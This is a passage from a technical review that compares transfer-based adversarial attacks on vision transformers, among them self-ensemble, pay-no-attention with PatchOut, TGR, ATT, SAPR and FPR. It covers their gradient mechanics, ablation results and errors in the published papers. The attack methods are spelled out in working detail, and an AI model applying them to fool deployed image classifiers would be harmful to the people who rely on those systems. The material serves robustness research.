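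Token refinement adds more weights and computation to the existing model than its one day of training suggests. The released code uses 3 by 3 convolutions that keep all the channels. On DeiT-B, one such convolution has 9 × 768² ≈ 5.3 million weights, and the linear layer has another 0.6 million. Eleven modules therefore add at least 65 million weights to a model of 86 million. They also add at least 11 billion multiplications to each forward pass, about two-thirds of the original amount. This is still less computation than a second model of the same size would add to the ensemble, provided that each module contains only one convolutional pass.

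Attackers can also combine self-ensemble with an ordinary ensemble, as Naseer and colleagues did with three models. Three DeiTs with twelve blocks each give 36 classifiers in three forward passes. These classifiers are much less varied than 36 separate models would be, because those from the same DeiT share early blocks, so an error in block 1 affects all twelve.

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) instead creates variety by altering copies of each source ViT. It drops some attention heads, rescales attention scores and mixes features in the feed-forward layers. It tunes these changes by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next settings, then combines the copies and automatically adjusts each one's weight in the ensemble. The classifiers in a self-ensemble differ only in where they stop. Altered copies can differ from the first changed layer onward, but each needs its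 own pass through the layers that follow the change.

### Models with few or no class tokens

Self-ensemble needs a class token after every block, which some of Wei and colleagues' source models lack. CaiT has one only in its later layers, and Visformer has none because it classifies from an average of its patch tokens, so the method seems to have little or nothing to attack on these two models. PiT carries a class token through all its blocks and projects it to a new length at each pooling layer, although Wei and colleagues also described it as having few or none.

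Naseer and colleagues replied that the average of the patch tokens can replace the class token, and they tested this on Swin and MLP-Mixer. The substitution is natural because both models already classify from an average of the patch tokens after the last block. MLP-Mixer's tokens also have the same length throughout, so its classifier can accept the average from any block, just as DeiT's can accept the class token from any block.

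Swin's tokens also change length between stages, a problem that averaging doesn't solve. Each of its four stages after the first merges neighbouring patches and doubles the token length. In the smallest standard version, tokens have 96 entries in the first stage and 768 in the last. The classifier takes 768 numbers, so it can't be applied to the shorter tokens. Without additional training, self-ensemble is therefore limited to the last stage, which has only two blocks. A refinement module could convert the shorter tokens to the right length, but the attacker would have to train it. The same limit applies to PiT and Visformer, whose tokens also change length between stages.

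In CaiT, by contrast, the patch tokens keep the same length, but the classifier was trained on a class token rather than an average of patches. An average would have the right dimensions, but the classifier would probably handle it poorly, as with the early class tokens in DeiT. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest for models like MLP-Mixer. For the others, self-ensemble either has fewer usable blocks or depends on refinement.

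### The need for training data

Refinement also requires labelled training data, whereas the other attacks on a single ViT (BIM, momentum and self-ensemble) need only the source model's weights and the image to attack. Naseer and colleagues trained their refinement modules on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training images. Many of the target models were trained on the same images, so the modules may learn features that help the attack transfer because the targets learned them too.

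How much this requirement matters depends on the attacker. Someone who trained the source model already has suitable data and needs only another day of computing. Someone who attacks ImageNet classifiers can download both the model and the dataset. The requirement becomes an obstacle when a company publishes a model but keeps its training images private, as is common with models trained on very large collections. The attacker could then try training the modules on other images, using the model's own final predictions as labels, though the ImageNet results do not show how well that would work.

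The refinement modules need to be trained only once. The attacker can then use them on any number of images, and other attackers can download them. An attacker with no data can still use self-ensemble alone, or the token method of Ren and colleagues, which carries over information from earlier steps of the attack and so has no modules to train. A fair comparison should treat refinement as an attack with access to extra data, because that access explains part of its gains over attacks without it.

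## How does the pay-no-attention attack work, and what does PatchOut add?

PNA needs neither extra training data nor a class token in every block. It works on any model with self-attention because it changes only how the gradient passes back through each head. Wei and colleagues combined it with PatchOut, which perturbs a random subset of patches at each step, and with an extra loss term that rewards large perturbations. They called the combination a dual attack, after PNA and PatchOut, but their main results also use the extra loss term.

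### A stop-gradient on the attention weights

PNA leaves the source model's forward pass unchanged, so the class scores and the loss are the same as in the unmodified model. It changes only the backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. During this pass, PNA applies a stop-gradient to the attention weights, which treats them as constants. In most software libraries this takes one line of code after the softmax, and it slightly reduces the computation needed for the backward pass.

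The gradient then passes through the head only along the value branch, where the attention weights still scale it. If the class token's attention weight is 30% for one patch and 1% for another, the first patch receives 30 times as much of the class token's gradient from that head.

Each step of PNA therefore uses the exact gradient of a slightly different network, one whose attention weights are fixed at their values for the current image. That network gives the same output as the source model on the current image but starts to differ once a pixel changes. The attacker recomputes the attention weights at every step, so a ten-step attack uses ten such networks.

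Wei and colleagues wrote that skipping attention lets the gradient focus on each patch individually instead of on complex interactions. This is only partly right, because the fixed attention weights still mix the tokens during the backward pass. One patch's gradient would be independent of the others only if every token attended only to itself.

### The skip gradient method

The idea of altering the backward pass came from work on CNNs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, studied ResNets, where each block adds the output of a small module f to its input: z ← z + f(z). The derivative of a block is 1 + f′, with the 1 coming from the skip connection. Over three blocks, the gradient contains the product

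(1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each combination of modules that the gradient can pass through or skip. The skip gradient method (SGM) multiplies every f′ by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, the route that skips all three modules keeps its full strength, while the route through all three is reduced to one-eighth.

Wu and colleagues ran BIM on ResNet-18 with 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16, sending the gradient back along different routes through the last three blocks. When the gradient skipped the last two modules, the attack's success rate on VGG-19 rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. Wei and colleagues later used the same design for their eight-path experiment on attention.

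They then tested SGM with ten steps of PGD and γ = 0.5, using eight source models to attack Inception-v3. The smallest gain was on ResNet-18, from 23.23% to 28.92%, and the largest was on DenseNet-169, from 30.90% to 60.45%. Repeated runs differed by less than a percentage point, so even the smallest gain was not due to chance. Wang and colleagues concluded more generally in their 2026 benchmark that adjusting the source model's backward pass consistently improves transfer.

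*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the SGM paper, applies the decay factor to both the attention and the feed-forward modules of a ViT. To compare this with PNA, we can treat each derivative as a single number, with D_v and D_a for the derivatives through the value and attention branches and D_f for the derivative through the feed-forward layers. Each method then multiplies the gradient by a different factor in each block.

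| Method | Factor for one block |
|---|---|
| Full gradient | (1 + D_f)(1 + D_v + D_a) |
| SGM on both modules | (1 + γD_f)(1 + γD_v + γD_a) |
| PNA | (1 + D_f)(1 + D_v) |

SGM weakens the two attention paths equally, whereas PNA removes one and leaves the other unchanged. Either method can reverse the sign of the gradient. If D_v is 0.4 and D_a is −1.6, the attention part of the factor is −0.2 for the full gradient, +0.4 for SGM with γ = 0.5, and +1.4 for PNA.

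SGM fails on a standard ViT when γ = 0, because the gradient can then travel only along the skip connections. From the last class token, these lead back only to the first class token, which is the same for every image, so no gradient reaches the pixels. PNA can delete the attention branch completely because the value branch still connects the class token to the patches.

### Perturbing some of the patches

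PatchOut changes the image that the source model receives during the attack. At each step, the attacker picks T of the 196 patches at random and sets a mask M to 1 on those patches and 0 elsewhere. The loss is then

J(f(x + M ⊙ δ), y)

The model's input has the current perturbation on the chosen patches and the clean image everywhere else. The gradient of the loss is zero on the patches left out, so their perturbation doesn't change. The attacker applies the full perturbation to all 196 patches only after the last step.

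Wei and colleagues compared PatchOut with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and with input diversity. They based PatchOut on a preliminary experiment that combined many small perturbations, each optimised on ten random patches. On average, the combined perturbation fooled seven other transformers more often than one optimised on the whole image.

PatchOut should also discourage perturbations whose parts work only in combination. With T = 130, the value used in the main experiments, any one patch is active in 66% of the steps, but any given pair is active together in only 44%, so an effect that needs both patches contributes to the gradient less often than one that needs a single patch. This would reduce the interactions that some researchers blame for overfitting, although Wei and colleagues did not measure them.

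They chose T = 130 patches per step after trying seven values from 10 to 196 without the extra loss term. At T = 196, PatchOut has no effect and the attack is BIM. Very small values fail because ten steps are too few to cover the image. At T = 10, about 59% of the patches would never be chosen. At T = 130, a patch is active in 6.6 of the ten steps on average, and practically none is missed.

### One step of the combined attack

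The third part of the attack adds the length of the perturbation to the quantity that the attacker maximises:

J(f(x + M ⊙ δ), y) + λ‖δ‖₂

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and λ is 0.1. The limit of 16 on each pixel stays in force, so this L2 term rewards using more of the budget without enlarging it. Starting from δ = 0, the attacker repeats four operations ten times:

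1. Choose 130 patches at random and build the mask.
2. Run the source model on the clean image plus the masked perturbation.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective, holding the attention weights constant.
4. Add 1.6 times the update direction to δ and clip every entry to between −16 and 16.

The last operation in the published algorithm uses the gradient itself rather than its sign. This is almost certainly an omission, because Wei and colleagues described PatchOut with all 196 patches as BIM, which uses the sign, and their step size of 1.6 is BIM's usual budget divided by ten.

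The size of the L2 term's effect supports the same conclusion. The term's gradient, λδ/‖δ‖₂, has a length of only 0.1. Without the sign operation, it would change a typical pixel value by about 0.0004 on the 0 to 255 scale at each step, which is far too little to matter. Yet adding the term to BIM raised success on other transformers by nearly 11 points.

### What the L2 term does once the sign is taken

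The gradient of the L2 term at each pixel has the same sign as the change already made there, so the term pushes the pixel further in that direction. Momentum has a similar effect, but it retains the sizes of past gradients, while the perturbation δ contains only the net result of past steps.

Without PatchOut, the attack is BIM at λ = 0. If λ were instead so large that the L2 term always outweighed the loss, every pixel would repeat its first step ten times and the result would be the FGSM image. Wei and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.001 to 10, with PatchOut on, and found that 0.1 worked best.

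The L2 term has a further effect with PatchOut, because the formula masks δ inside the loss but not inside the norm. In a patch that is left out, the loss contributes no gradient, so the L2 term alone determines the gradient's sign. A pixel there then takes a full step of 1.6 in the direction of its existing perturbation, however small λ is.

The table tracks one pixel, assuming that the L2 push has size 0.5 whenever the pixel differs from its original value. For simplicity, the loss gradients are the same for both attacks.

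| Step | Patch active | Loss gradient | Total change, PatchOut alone | Total change, PatchOut and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| 3 | No | 0 | +1.6 | +3.2 |
| 4 | Yes | −0.3 | 0 | +4.8 |
| 5 | Yes | −2.0 | −1.6 | +3.2 |
| 6 | No | 0 | −1.6 | +4.8 |

At steps 3 and 6, the L2 term moves a pixel that PatchOut alone would leave unchanged. At step 4 it outweighs a weak gradient in the opposite direction, but at step 5 a strong gradient outweighs it. Over ten steps, PatchOut alone moves a pixel between six and seven times on average, which limits the average change to about 10.6. The L2 term lets nearly every pixel move at nearly every step, while the model still receives only a random part of the perturbation each time.

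### How much of the gain comes from PNA?

Wei and colleagues measured each part's contribution by crafting adversarial images on ViT-B/16 from 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives average success rates in per cent. The robust CNNs were trained to resist such images.

| Parts added to BIM | Other transformers | Normal CNNs | Robust CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
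| L2 term | 37.79 | 16.55 | 10.00 |
| PNA | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |
| PatchOut and L2 term | 48.82 | 24.55 | 14.67 |
| L2 term and PNA | 49.69 | 22.36 | 13.54 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

They described these images only as randomly sampled, but they must have excluded any that the targets already misclassified. The normal CNNs get roughly a fifth of clean ImageNet images wrong, so a success rate of 10.63% would be impossible on unselected images.

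The full attack gains 32.2 points over BIM on other transformers. PNA is the strongest single part, but its contribution depends on which other parts are already in the attack. It adds 15.5 points to plain BIM, 11.9 when the L2 term is present, and 10.3 when both other parts are, or about a third to a half of the total gain. On normal CNNs its share varies more, from 5.8 points out of 25.6 when only the L2 term is present to 11.7 when both other parts are.

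The rest of the gain comes from PatchOut and the L2 term, neither of which depends on attention. An attacker could add the L2 term to an attack on any model, and could perturb random squares of an image as easily for a CNN as for a ViT. The L2 term also adds more on its own than PatchOut does, although the name "dual attack" leaves it out. The full attack's success rate is therefore a poor measure of the effect of removing the attention gradient.

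Wei and colleagues concluded that PNA, PatchOut and the L2 term complement one another. PatchOut and the L2 term clearly do. On normal CNNs, PatchOut adds only 1.9 points to BIM alone, but 8.0 when the L2 term is present and 13.9 when PNA is present as well. The L2 term would explain this because it is unmasked and so restores the movement that PatchOut takes away. PNA and the L2 term overlap slightly. On transformers, they add 22.7 points together, less than the 26.3-point sum of their separate gains. PNA and PatchOut were not tested together without the L2 term, so we can't tell whether they reinforce each other directly.

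Part of the L2 term's benefit may come from making the perturbation larger. Every attack in the table has the same limit of 16 per pixel, but the average change within that limit may differ between attacks, and Wei and colleagues did not report it. PatchOut's gain is harder to explain this way, because PatchOut updates each pixel less often.

Wei and colleagues chose the values of T and λ that worked best against their target transformers, which a real attacker could not do. This also favours the full attack a little, and it affects the gains from the other two parts more because PNA has no such setting.

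The baseline is uncertain, since BIM reached 29.92% in the eight-path experiment but 26.97% here. A different sample of images probably doesn't explain the difference, because PNA's rate is 42.47% in both experiments. If the higher baseline is right, the full attack's gain falls from 32.2 to 29.2 points, and PNA would still account for between a third and a half of that gain.

### Adding momentum and the skip gradient method

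Wei and colleagues also combined their attack with momentum (MI) and with SGM. With SGM, they applied the decay factor of 0.5 only to the feed-forward modules, so the factor for one block was (1 + 0.5D_f)(1 + D_v). The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Other transformers | Normal CNNs | Robust CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 49.10 | 35.63 | 21.53 |
| MI with the dual attack | 59.70 | 48.79 | 30.13 |
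| SGM | 52.28 | 31.73 | 15.64 |
| SGM with the dual attack | 63.48 | 52.31 | 31.37 |

The dual attack raises success on transformers by 10.6 points over MI and 11.2 over SGM, about a third of the 32.2 points it adds to plain BIM. Much of its benefit to BIM therefore overlaps with what momentum or SGM already provides.

Adding momentum to the dual attack barely raises its success rate on transformers, from 59.15% to 59.70%, as one would expect if the L2 term already provides most of momentum's benefit. Adding SGM raises the rate by about four points, perhaps because it changes the feed-forward gradients, which PNA leaves unchanged. On normal CNNs, however, both additions help considerably, and the overlap between momentum and the L2 term does not explain this.

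It is unclear which source models these figures describe. According to the caption and the text, all the images came from ViT-B/16. But all six baseline figures for MI and SGM match, to within rounding, the averages that Wei and colleagues reported elsewhere for four source models (ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S-24 and Visformer-S). Either the caption is wrong and every row is an average over the four models, or the table compares baselines averaged over four models with combinations crafted on ViT-B/16 alone.

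In the second case, each gain would mix the effect of the dual attack with the effect of changing the source. The error would probably be small on transformers, where the dual attack averages 58.67% over the four sources and 59.15% from ViT-B/16 in the component experiment. On normal CNNs, the corresponding rates are 42.61% and 36.23%. ViT-B/16 appears to be a weaker source than average against these CNNs, so the table would, if anything, understate the gain.

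The text also gives relative improvements of 28.54% over MI and 102.49% over SGM on robust CNNs, but the table's values work out to 39.9% and 100.6%. The released code does not settle which sources are right. Wei, Chen and colleagues, in *PNA-PatchOut*, provide separate versions of the attack for BIM, MI and SGM, but the instructions list ViT-L/16, LeViT-256, CaiT-S-24 and TNT-S as source models. Only CaiT-S-24 is among the four in the paper, so following the instructions as written does not repeat the published experiment.

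## Is it better to cut attention gradients or to reshape them?

PNA removes the attention branch from the gradient, but most later attacks on a single ViT keep it in some form. Token gradient regularization (TGR), from Zhang, Huang and colleagues, shrinks the branch and deletes its most extreme entries. Other attacks change the forward pass, so that each gradient comes from a slightly different model. On ViT-B/16, shrinking the attention branch and removing it improve transfer by about the same amount. Changing the attention in the forward pass can improve transfer more, but how much more depends heavily on which blocks the attacker changes.

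### How TGR works

TGR leaves the forward pass alone. During the backward pass, it changes the gradient at three components of every block: the attention map, the layer that computes the queries, keys and values (QKV), and the feed-forward layers. At each component it does two things:

1. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed factor, which is 0.25 for the attention map and the feed-forward layers and 0.75 for QKV.
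2. It finds the most extreme tokens and sets their gradients to zero.

At the QKV and feed-forward components, the gradient is a matrix with one row per token and one column per channel (one entry of the token vector). Within each channel, TGR ranks the tokens and deletes the top k and bottom k entries. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used k = 1, which removes 2 of the 197 entries in each channel, or about 1%.

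(Their pseudocode instead deletes an extreme token's whole row, across all channels. If TGR did this for the extremes of each of the 768 channels in ViT-B/16, hardly any token would survive, so the channel-by-channel description is probably the right one.)

Each head's attention map has a 197 by 197 gradient matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the loss changes with the attention from token i to token j. TGR finds the extreme entries and deletes the entire row and column of each. With k = 1, this removes at most two rows and two columns, or 784 of 38,809 entries.

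The table gives a worked example for one channel of a feed-forward component with five tokens and k = 1. The last two rows show alternative readings of "bottom k".

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | +8 | −6 | +2 | +1 | −3 | 22.64 |
| After scaling by 0.25 | +2 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 1.42 |
| Most positive and most negative deleted | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0.18 |
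| Largest and smallest in magnitude deleted | 0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.49 |

Suppose the extreme entries in an attention map for the same five tokens are at row 2, column 4 and row 5, column 1. TGR deletes rows 2 and 5 and columns 1 and 4, which leaves 9 of the 25 entries. In the full model, deletion removes only about 2% of the map.

The scaling factors compound along the attention branch, because a gradient that leaves the attention map must still pass through QKV. TGR therefore keeps 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, of the attention branch, compared with 75% of the value branch. If each derivative is again a single number, and if we ignore the deletions, the factor for one block is

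(1 + 0.25D_f)(1 + 0.75D_v + 0.19D_a)

PNA sets the last term to zero and leaves the other two at full strength.

### Can deleting the smallest gradients reduce the variance?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe the extreme tokens as those in the top k or bottom k by gradient magnitude. Taken literally, the bottom k are the gradients closest to zero, and deleting those can hardly change the variance. If a channel has n gradients with mean m, setting one gradient g to zero lowers the variance by

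(g/n) × [(1 + 1/n)g − 2m]

When g is close to zero, the variance barely changes. The variance rises when g has the same sign as the mean and is less than about twice the mean in magnitude.

In the example, deleting only the +1 would lower the original variance from 22.64 to 22.56, while deleting only the −6 would lower it to 13.04. A rule meant to reduce variance should therefore delete the most positive and most negative values, which is probably what "bottom k" means. The literal reading would also make little sense for the attention map, since TGR would choose a row and a column to delete based on an entry that has almost no effect on the loss.

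Deleting the largest gradient in a channel is not always worthwhile. If all the channel's gradients lie between 4 and 5, replacing one with zero creates an outlier. TGR's rule makes sense if token gradients usually cluster around zero, with a few far from it.

### Which parts of TGR matter?

Gradient variance in ViT-B/16 depends strongly on depth, which the averages don't show. With the momentum attack (MI), Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured a variance of 7.5 in the deepest third of the blocks, 37.6 in the middle third and 70.9 in the shallowest. The gradient is computed from the deepest block back to the shallowest, so its variance grows more than ninefold along the way. With TGR it grows about fourfold, from 1.7 to 6.6. The scaling alone probably accounts for much of this difference.

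They also applied TGR to different combinations of components, again with ViT-B/16 as the source model. The table gives average success rates in per cent, and the average for transformers includes ViT-B/16 itself.

| Components changed | Eight transformers | Four CNNs | Three robust CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MI) | 56.2 | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| Feed-forward | 57.3 | 30.0 | 19.9 |
| QKV | 64.1 | 33.7 | 23.1 |
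| Attention map | 67.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| QKV and feed-forward | 66.0 | 35.5 | 23.7 |
| Attention map and feed-forward | 69.3 | 39.4 | 26.6 |
| Attention map and QKV | 69.7 | 40.0 | 27.3 |
| All three | 73.6 | 42.7 | 29.3 |

Changing the gradients of the attention map alone provides 11.2 of the 17.4 points that TGR gains on transformers. Changing those of the feed-forward component adds 1.1 points to MI, but 3.9 when TGR already changes the other two components, so testing it alone can understate its contribution. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the drop in transfer when k exceeds three to changing the original gradient too much.

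Damping and deleting gradients also helps when the source model has no attention. The same team applied TGR to the feature maps of a 152-layer ResNet and reached a success rate of 67.6% on Inception-ResNet-v2, compared with 50.8% for MI. TGR also beat MI by 11.2 and 5.5 points on two robust CNNs. Some of TGR's benefit on ViTs may therefore come from a general effect on deep networks.

TGR takes little more computation than MI. It needs no training and no additional forward or backward passes, and it only adds the work of finding the gradients' extremes and multiplying the gradients by constants.

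### Shrinking the extremes instead of deleting them

The largest token gradient may belong to an important feature, and TGR throws that information away. Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, made this objection and proposed adaptive token tuning (ATT), which roughly halves the extreme gradients. In block l, it multiplies them by

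γ + λ(1 − √(Φₗ / Φₗ₊₁))

where Φₗ is the variance of the token gradients in that block, Φₗ₊₁ is the variance in the next deeper block, γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.01. The factor falls when the variance jumps from one block to the next.

With these settings, the factor adapts only slightly. It is 0.49 if the variance quadruples between neighbouring blocks and 0.41 if the variance increases a hundredfold. Yet Ming and colleagues found that the adaptive factor beat a fixed one by 0.6 to 3.8 points for all four source models and all three groups of targets. These gains are surprisingly large for so small a change, and each comes from a single fixed random seed. Larger values of λ made the variance smoother across blocks but did not always improve transfer, which is further evidence that low variance alone is not enough.

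The evidence that halving gradients works better than deleting them is thin. With ViT-B/16 as the source model, the fixed version of ATT's rescaling reached 46.2% on the four ordinary CNNs, against 42.7% for TGR. The adaptive version reached 47.5%, but another of Ming and colleagues' ablations gives 43.3% for adaptive rescaling with patch selection added, even though patch selection improved the full attack. They also published the same figures for ViT-B/16 twice, once broken down by component and once by technique. We cannot determine from these figures which part of ATT contributes most to its performance.

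ATT also removes the attention gradient in the deepest blocks, as PNA does, and only shrinks it in the earlier blocks. The attacker has to tune the number of blocks and the scaling factors for each source model.

ATT also replaces PatchOut's uniform random choice of patches with a choice based on Grad-CAM importance. Less important patches are more likely to lose their perturbation for a step, and the attack leaves out more patches as it proceeds. If c is a patch's importance on a scale from 0 to 1, ATT uses the value 1 − (t/T)(1 − c) at step t of T. For a patch with c = 0.2, this value falls from 0.92 at the first of ten steps to 0.2 at the last. Two further constants convert the value into a probability of keeping the patch. With ViT-B/16 as the source, replacing PatchOut with this scheme raised average success from 77.1% to 80.3% on transformers and from 51.7% to 54.1% on CNNs.

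The importance map requires one extra calculation before the attack starts. Ming and colleagues measured efficiency by counting the steps until the target first misclassifies the image. With ViT-B/16 as the source and DeiT-B as the target, ATT took 4.1 steps on average and TGR with PatchOut took 5.8. A transfer attacker cannot use this advantage to stop early, because the attacker cannot see when the target misclassifies the image.

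### Full, damped and absent gradients compared

The most direct comparison comes from the TGR experiments. MI uses the full attention gradient, PNA uses none of it, and TGR, when applied only to the attention map, uses a damped version. All three use momentum, craft images on ViT-B/16 and leave the feed-forward gradients unchanged. The last column below averages the published PNA results for each target.

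| Targets | Full (%) | Damped (%) | Absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight transformers, including the source | 56.2 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| Four CNNs | 29.0 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| Three robust CNNs | 19.5 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

Damping and cutting are tied on transformers. Cutting leads by less than one point on CNNs, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 1,000 images. Both clearly beat the full gradient. The damped version also deletes the extreme rows and columns, so we can't tell whether shrinking the gradient alone would do as well.

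Ming and colleagues tested ATT on other source models, varying the number of deep blocks in which they removed the attention gradient instead of shrinking it. Across all the settings they plotted, average success varied by at most 0.9 points on ViT-B/16, 0.6 on PiT-B, 1.6 on CaiT-S-24 and 1.0 on Visformer-S. On Visformer-S, success was highest when they didn't remove the gradient in any block. Once an attack shrinks the attention gradient, removing the rest evidently makes little difference.

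The full version of TGR beats PNA by 6.2 points on transformers, but this doesn't show that damping attention gradients is better than cutting them, because TGR also changes the QKV and feed-forward gradients, which PNA does not change. A fair test would keep those changes and set the attention factor to zero.

Ren and colleagues measured a success rate of 60.6% for PNA in five blocks of ViT-B, and TGR reached 63.2% in the same blocks. Gradient normalization scaling (GNS), a 2024 refinement of TGR that normalises and scales the milder gradients, reached 62.7%. The small leads over PNA may again come from changes outside the attention map.

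### Shuffling the patches

An attacker can also keep the gradient rule and change the model that produces the gradient. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Restructure Embedded Patches* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2022) does this with self-attention patches restructure (SAPR). At every attention layer in each forward pass, SAPR draws a random number and, if it is below a threshold, shuffles the patch tokens entering that layer.

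They argued that the new order gives self-attention more diverse connections between patches. In a standard ViT, however, self-attention ignores the order of its inputs. The model encodes each patch's position in its token before the first block, so shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Each patch still attends to every other patch as much as it did before the shuffle.

In a standard ViT, SAPR's shuffle can change the class scores only if the skip connection adds the layer's outputs to tokens that are still in their original order, so that each patch receives an update computed for a different patch. Swin is different because its tokens attend only within local windows, so shuffling changes which patches can interact.

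Zhou and colleagues combined SAPR with momentum and ran the attack for 50 steps at the usual perturbation budget of 16. The table gives average success rates on nine targets, including CNNs, transformers and models that mix patches without attention.

| Source model | Threshold | Momentum (%) | Momentum with SAPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.15 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S | 0.3 | 27.3 | 53.1 |
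| T2T-24 | 0.5 | 24.1 | 43.1 |
| Swin-L | 0.3 | 10.0 | 22.1 |

They chose the thresholds by testing values in steps of 0.05 on 11 source models and averaging over 60 targets. Success rose with the threshold and then fell, and most source models did best between 0.15 and 0.45. On ViT-B/16, a threshold of 0.15 would shuffle fewer than two of the twelve blocks per step on average, assuming the random number is uniform between 0 and 1. The paper's notation specifies a standard normal distribution, but a threshold of 0.15 would then trigger a shuffle 56% of the time, and a threshold of zero would trigger one 50% of the time.

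SAPR keeps the full gradient through the altered model and needs no extra passes or training. Its gains therefore show that an attack can improve a good deal without deliberately weakening the attention branch. However, the experiments did not include a version of SAPR that also removed that branch.

### Diversifying attention and remembering earlier outputs

Ren and colleagues' forward propagation refinement (FPR) combines attention map diversification (AMD), which randomly reweights the attention maps, with momentum token embedding (MTE). MTE replaces the output E of every attention and feed-forward module with a running total:

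Êₜ = η · Êₜ₋₁ + s · Eₜ

For ViT-B, s is 0.8 and η is 0.3. If a module's output stayed the same throughout the attack, MTE would pass on 0.8 times that output at the first step, 1.04 times at the second and 1.112 times at the third, with the factor approaching 1.14. But the stored outputs are constants when the attacker computes a new gradient, so the gradient through the module is always multiplied by 0.8. On ViT-B, MTE therefore slightly strengthens the modules in the forward pass and weakens them in the backward pass. For the other three source models, the settings weaken them in both passes.

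With ViT-B as the source, AMD and MTE together reached 84.7% on other transformers and 83.8% on CNNs, more than either part alone.

AMD's success depends on which blocks the attacker applies it to. The best set for ViT-B is the first, second, fifth, tenth and twelfth blocks. When Ren and colleagues applied AMD to all twelve, success fell to 34.1% on transformers and 47.0% on CNNs, below the 51.6% and 50.2% of plain momentum. With five randomly chosen blocks, the full FPR attack reached only 67.7% and 70.7%, less than MTE alone (78.4% and 79.6%). DeiT-B was less sensitive to the choice, and random blocks lowered success by 2.9 points on transformers and 2.0 on CNNs.

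The choice of blocks also affects the comparison with gradient methods. AMD beats TGR by 17.1 points when both are applied only to the five blocks that suit AMD. When TGR is applied to every block, as it normally is, it averages 76.9% and AMD's lead falls to 3.4 points. Most of the larger gap therefore came from restricting TGR to too few blocks.

Ren and colleagues recommend starting at the first block, applying AMD to every third to fifth block after it, and then trying the blocks next to each. An attacker needs a way to score these trials, for example with a set of stand-in target models, so FPR takes more work to set up than TGR. Once tuned, FPR needs only one forward and one backward pass per step. MTE must also store 24 module outputs, or about 3.6 million numbers for each image on ViT-B. The experiments ran on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

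An experimenter could test whether reshaping attention makes cutting its gradient unnecessary by running AMD with a stop-gradient on the new attention weights. If transfer improved further, the gradient through the attention branch would still be reducing transfer even when the attention patterns vary.

### Using a ViT's redundant computation

Liu and colleagues found that a ViT's accuracy on ImageNet remained stable when they removed up to half the patch tokens or half the attention weights. They reasoned that an attacker could use this redundancy to vary the source model. They rearranged the attention scores and heads, and also tried three operations outside the attention map.

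One method averages several copies of the feed-forward layers, each with different neurons disabled. Attack success rose as the maximum number of copies increased from one to five, and disabling 30% of the neurons worked best. Another method adds tokens from the clean image at each block, which helped most at a sampling ratio of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

The remaining operation appends extra tokens to the image and trains them to make the source model harder to attack. The attacker can train them separately for each image or once on a small set of images. The table gives average success rates in per cent over eight models, including the source model, ViT-B/16. Without extra tokens, MI reached 54.1%.

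| Number of extra tokens | Trained for each image | Trained once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.5 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 62.7 | 27.0 |
| 100 | 63.3 | 50.6 |
| 200 | 66.7 | 66.4 |
| 400 | 68.3 | 69.8 |

Tokens trained once are harmful in small numbers and become the better option only at 400. Adding that many means the model handles 597 tokens instead of 197, and each attention map has about nine times as many entries. Training tokens for each image avoids the harm but adds a round of training to every step of the attack. The additional feed-forward copies also need computation. The method's strongest settings therefore add a lot of computation, although Liu and colleagues present it as using computation that the model would otherwise waste.

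The complete attack learns which operations to use in each block. It keeps a probability for each operation in each block. At each step, it samples several operations per block and then raises the probability of choices that were followed by a high loss. The loss comes from the source model, so the procedure doesn't directly reward transfer. The experiments on single operations also don't show how much the learned choices add over random ones.

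With ViT-B/16 as the source model, the complete attack averaged 85.0% on the seven other models, compared with 47.9% for MI. The attack keeps most of the attention branch. Zeroing a score blocks the gradient through that score, but the attack does this only for randomly chosen pairs of tokens, and its other operations let the gradient pass through attention as usual. An attacker who varies the source model enough can evidently get strong transfer without systematically cutting or damping the attention gradient.

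## Which method transfers best when the comparison is fair?

Liu and colleagues' redundancy attack has the highest transfer rates from a ViT in the most uniform comparison so far, the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues. The full version of TGR also beats PNA in every comparison that tests both under the same conditions. Self-ensemble is harder to rank. Two studies compared it with PNA, but one left out token refinement and the other used a different source model.

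### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues suspected that some papers had relied on inadequate baselines, so they reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. They used 1,000 images from a standard set for this research, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The perturbation budget was 16, and untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6. Attacks that change the source model or its gradients used momentum unless they had their own update rule.

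Nine of the ten attacks designed for transformers used a ViT as the source. The exception was self-ensemble with token refinement, which used its own trained model, probably one of the DeiTs with refinement modules that Naseer and colleagues promised to release. In the table below, the first two columns of percentages are averages of the published success rates on undefended targets, and the last is the benchmark's own average.

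| Attack | PiT, Visformer and Swin | Four CNNs | Published average |
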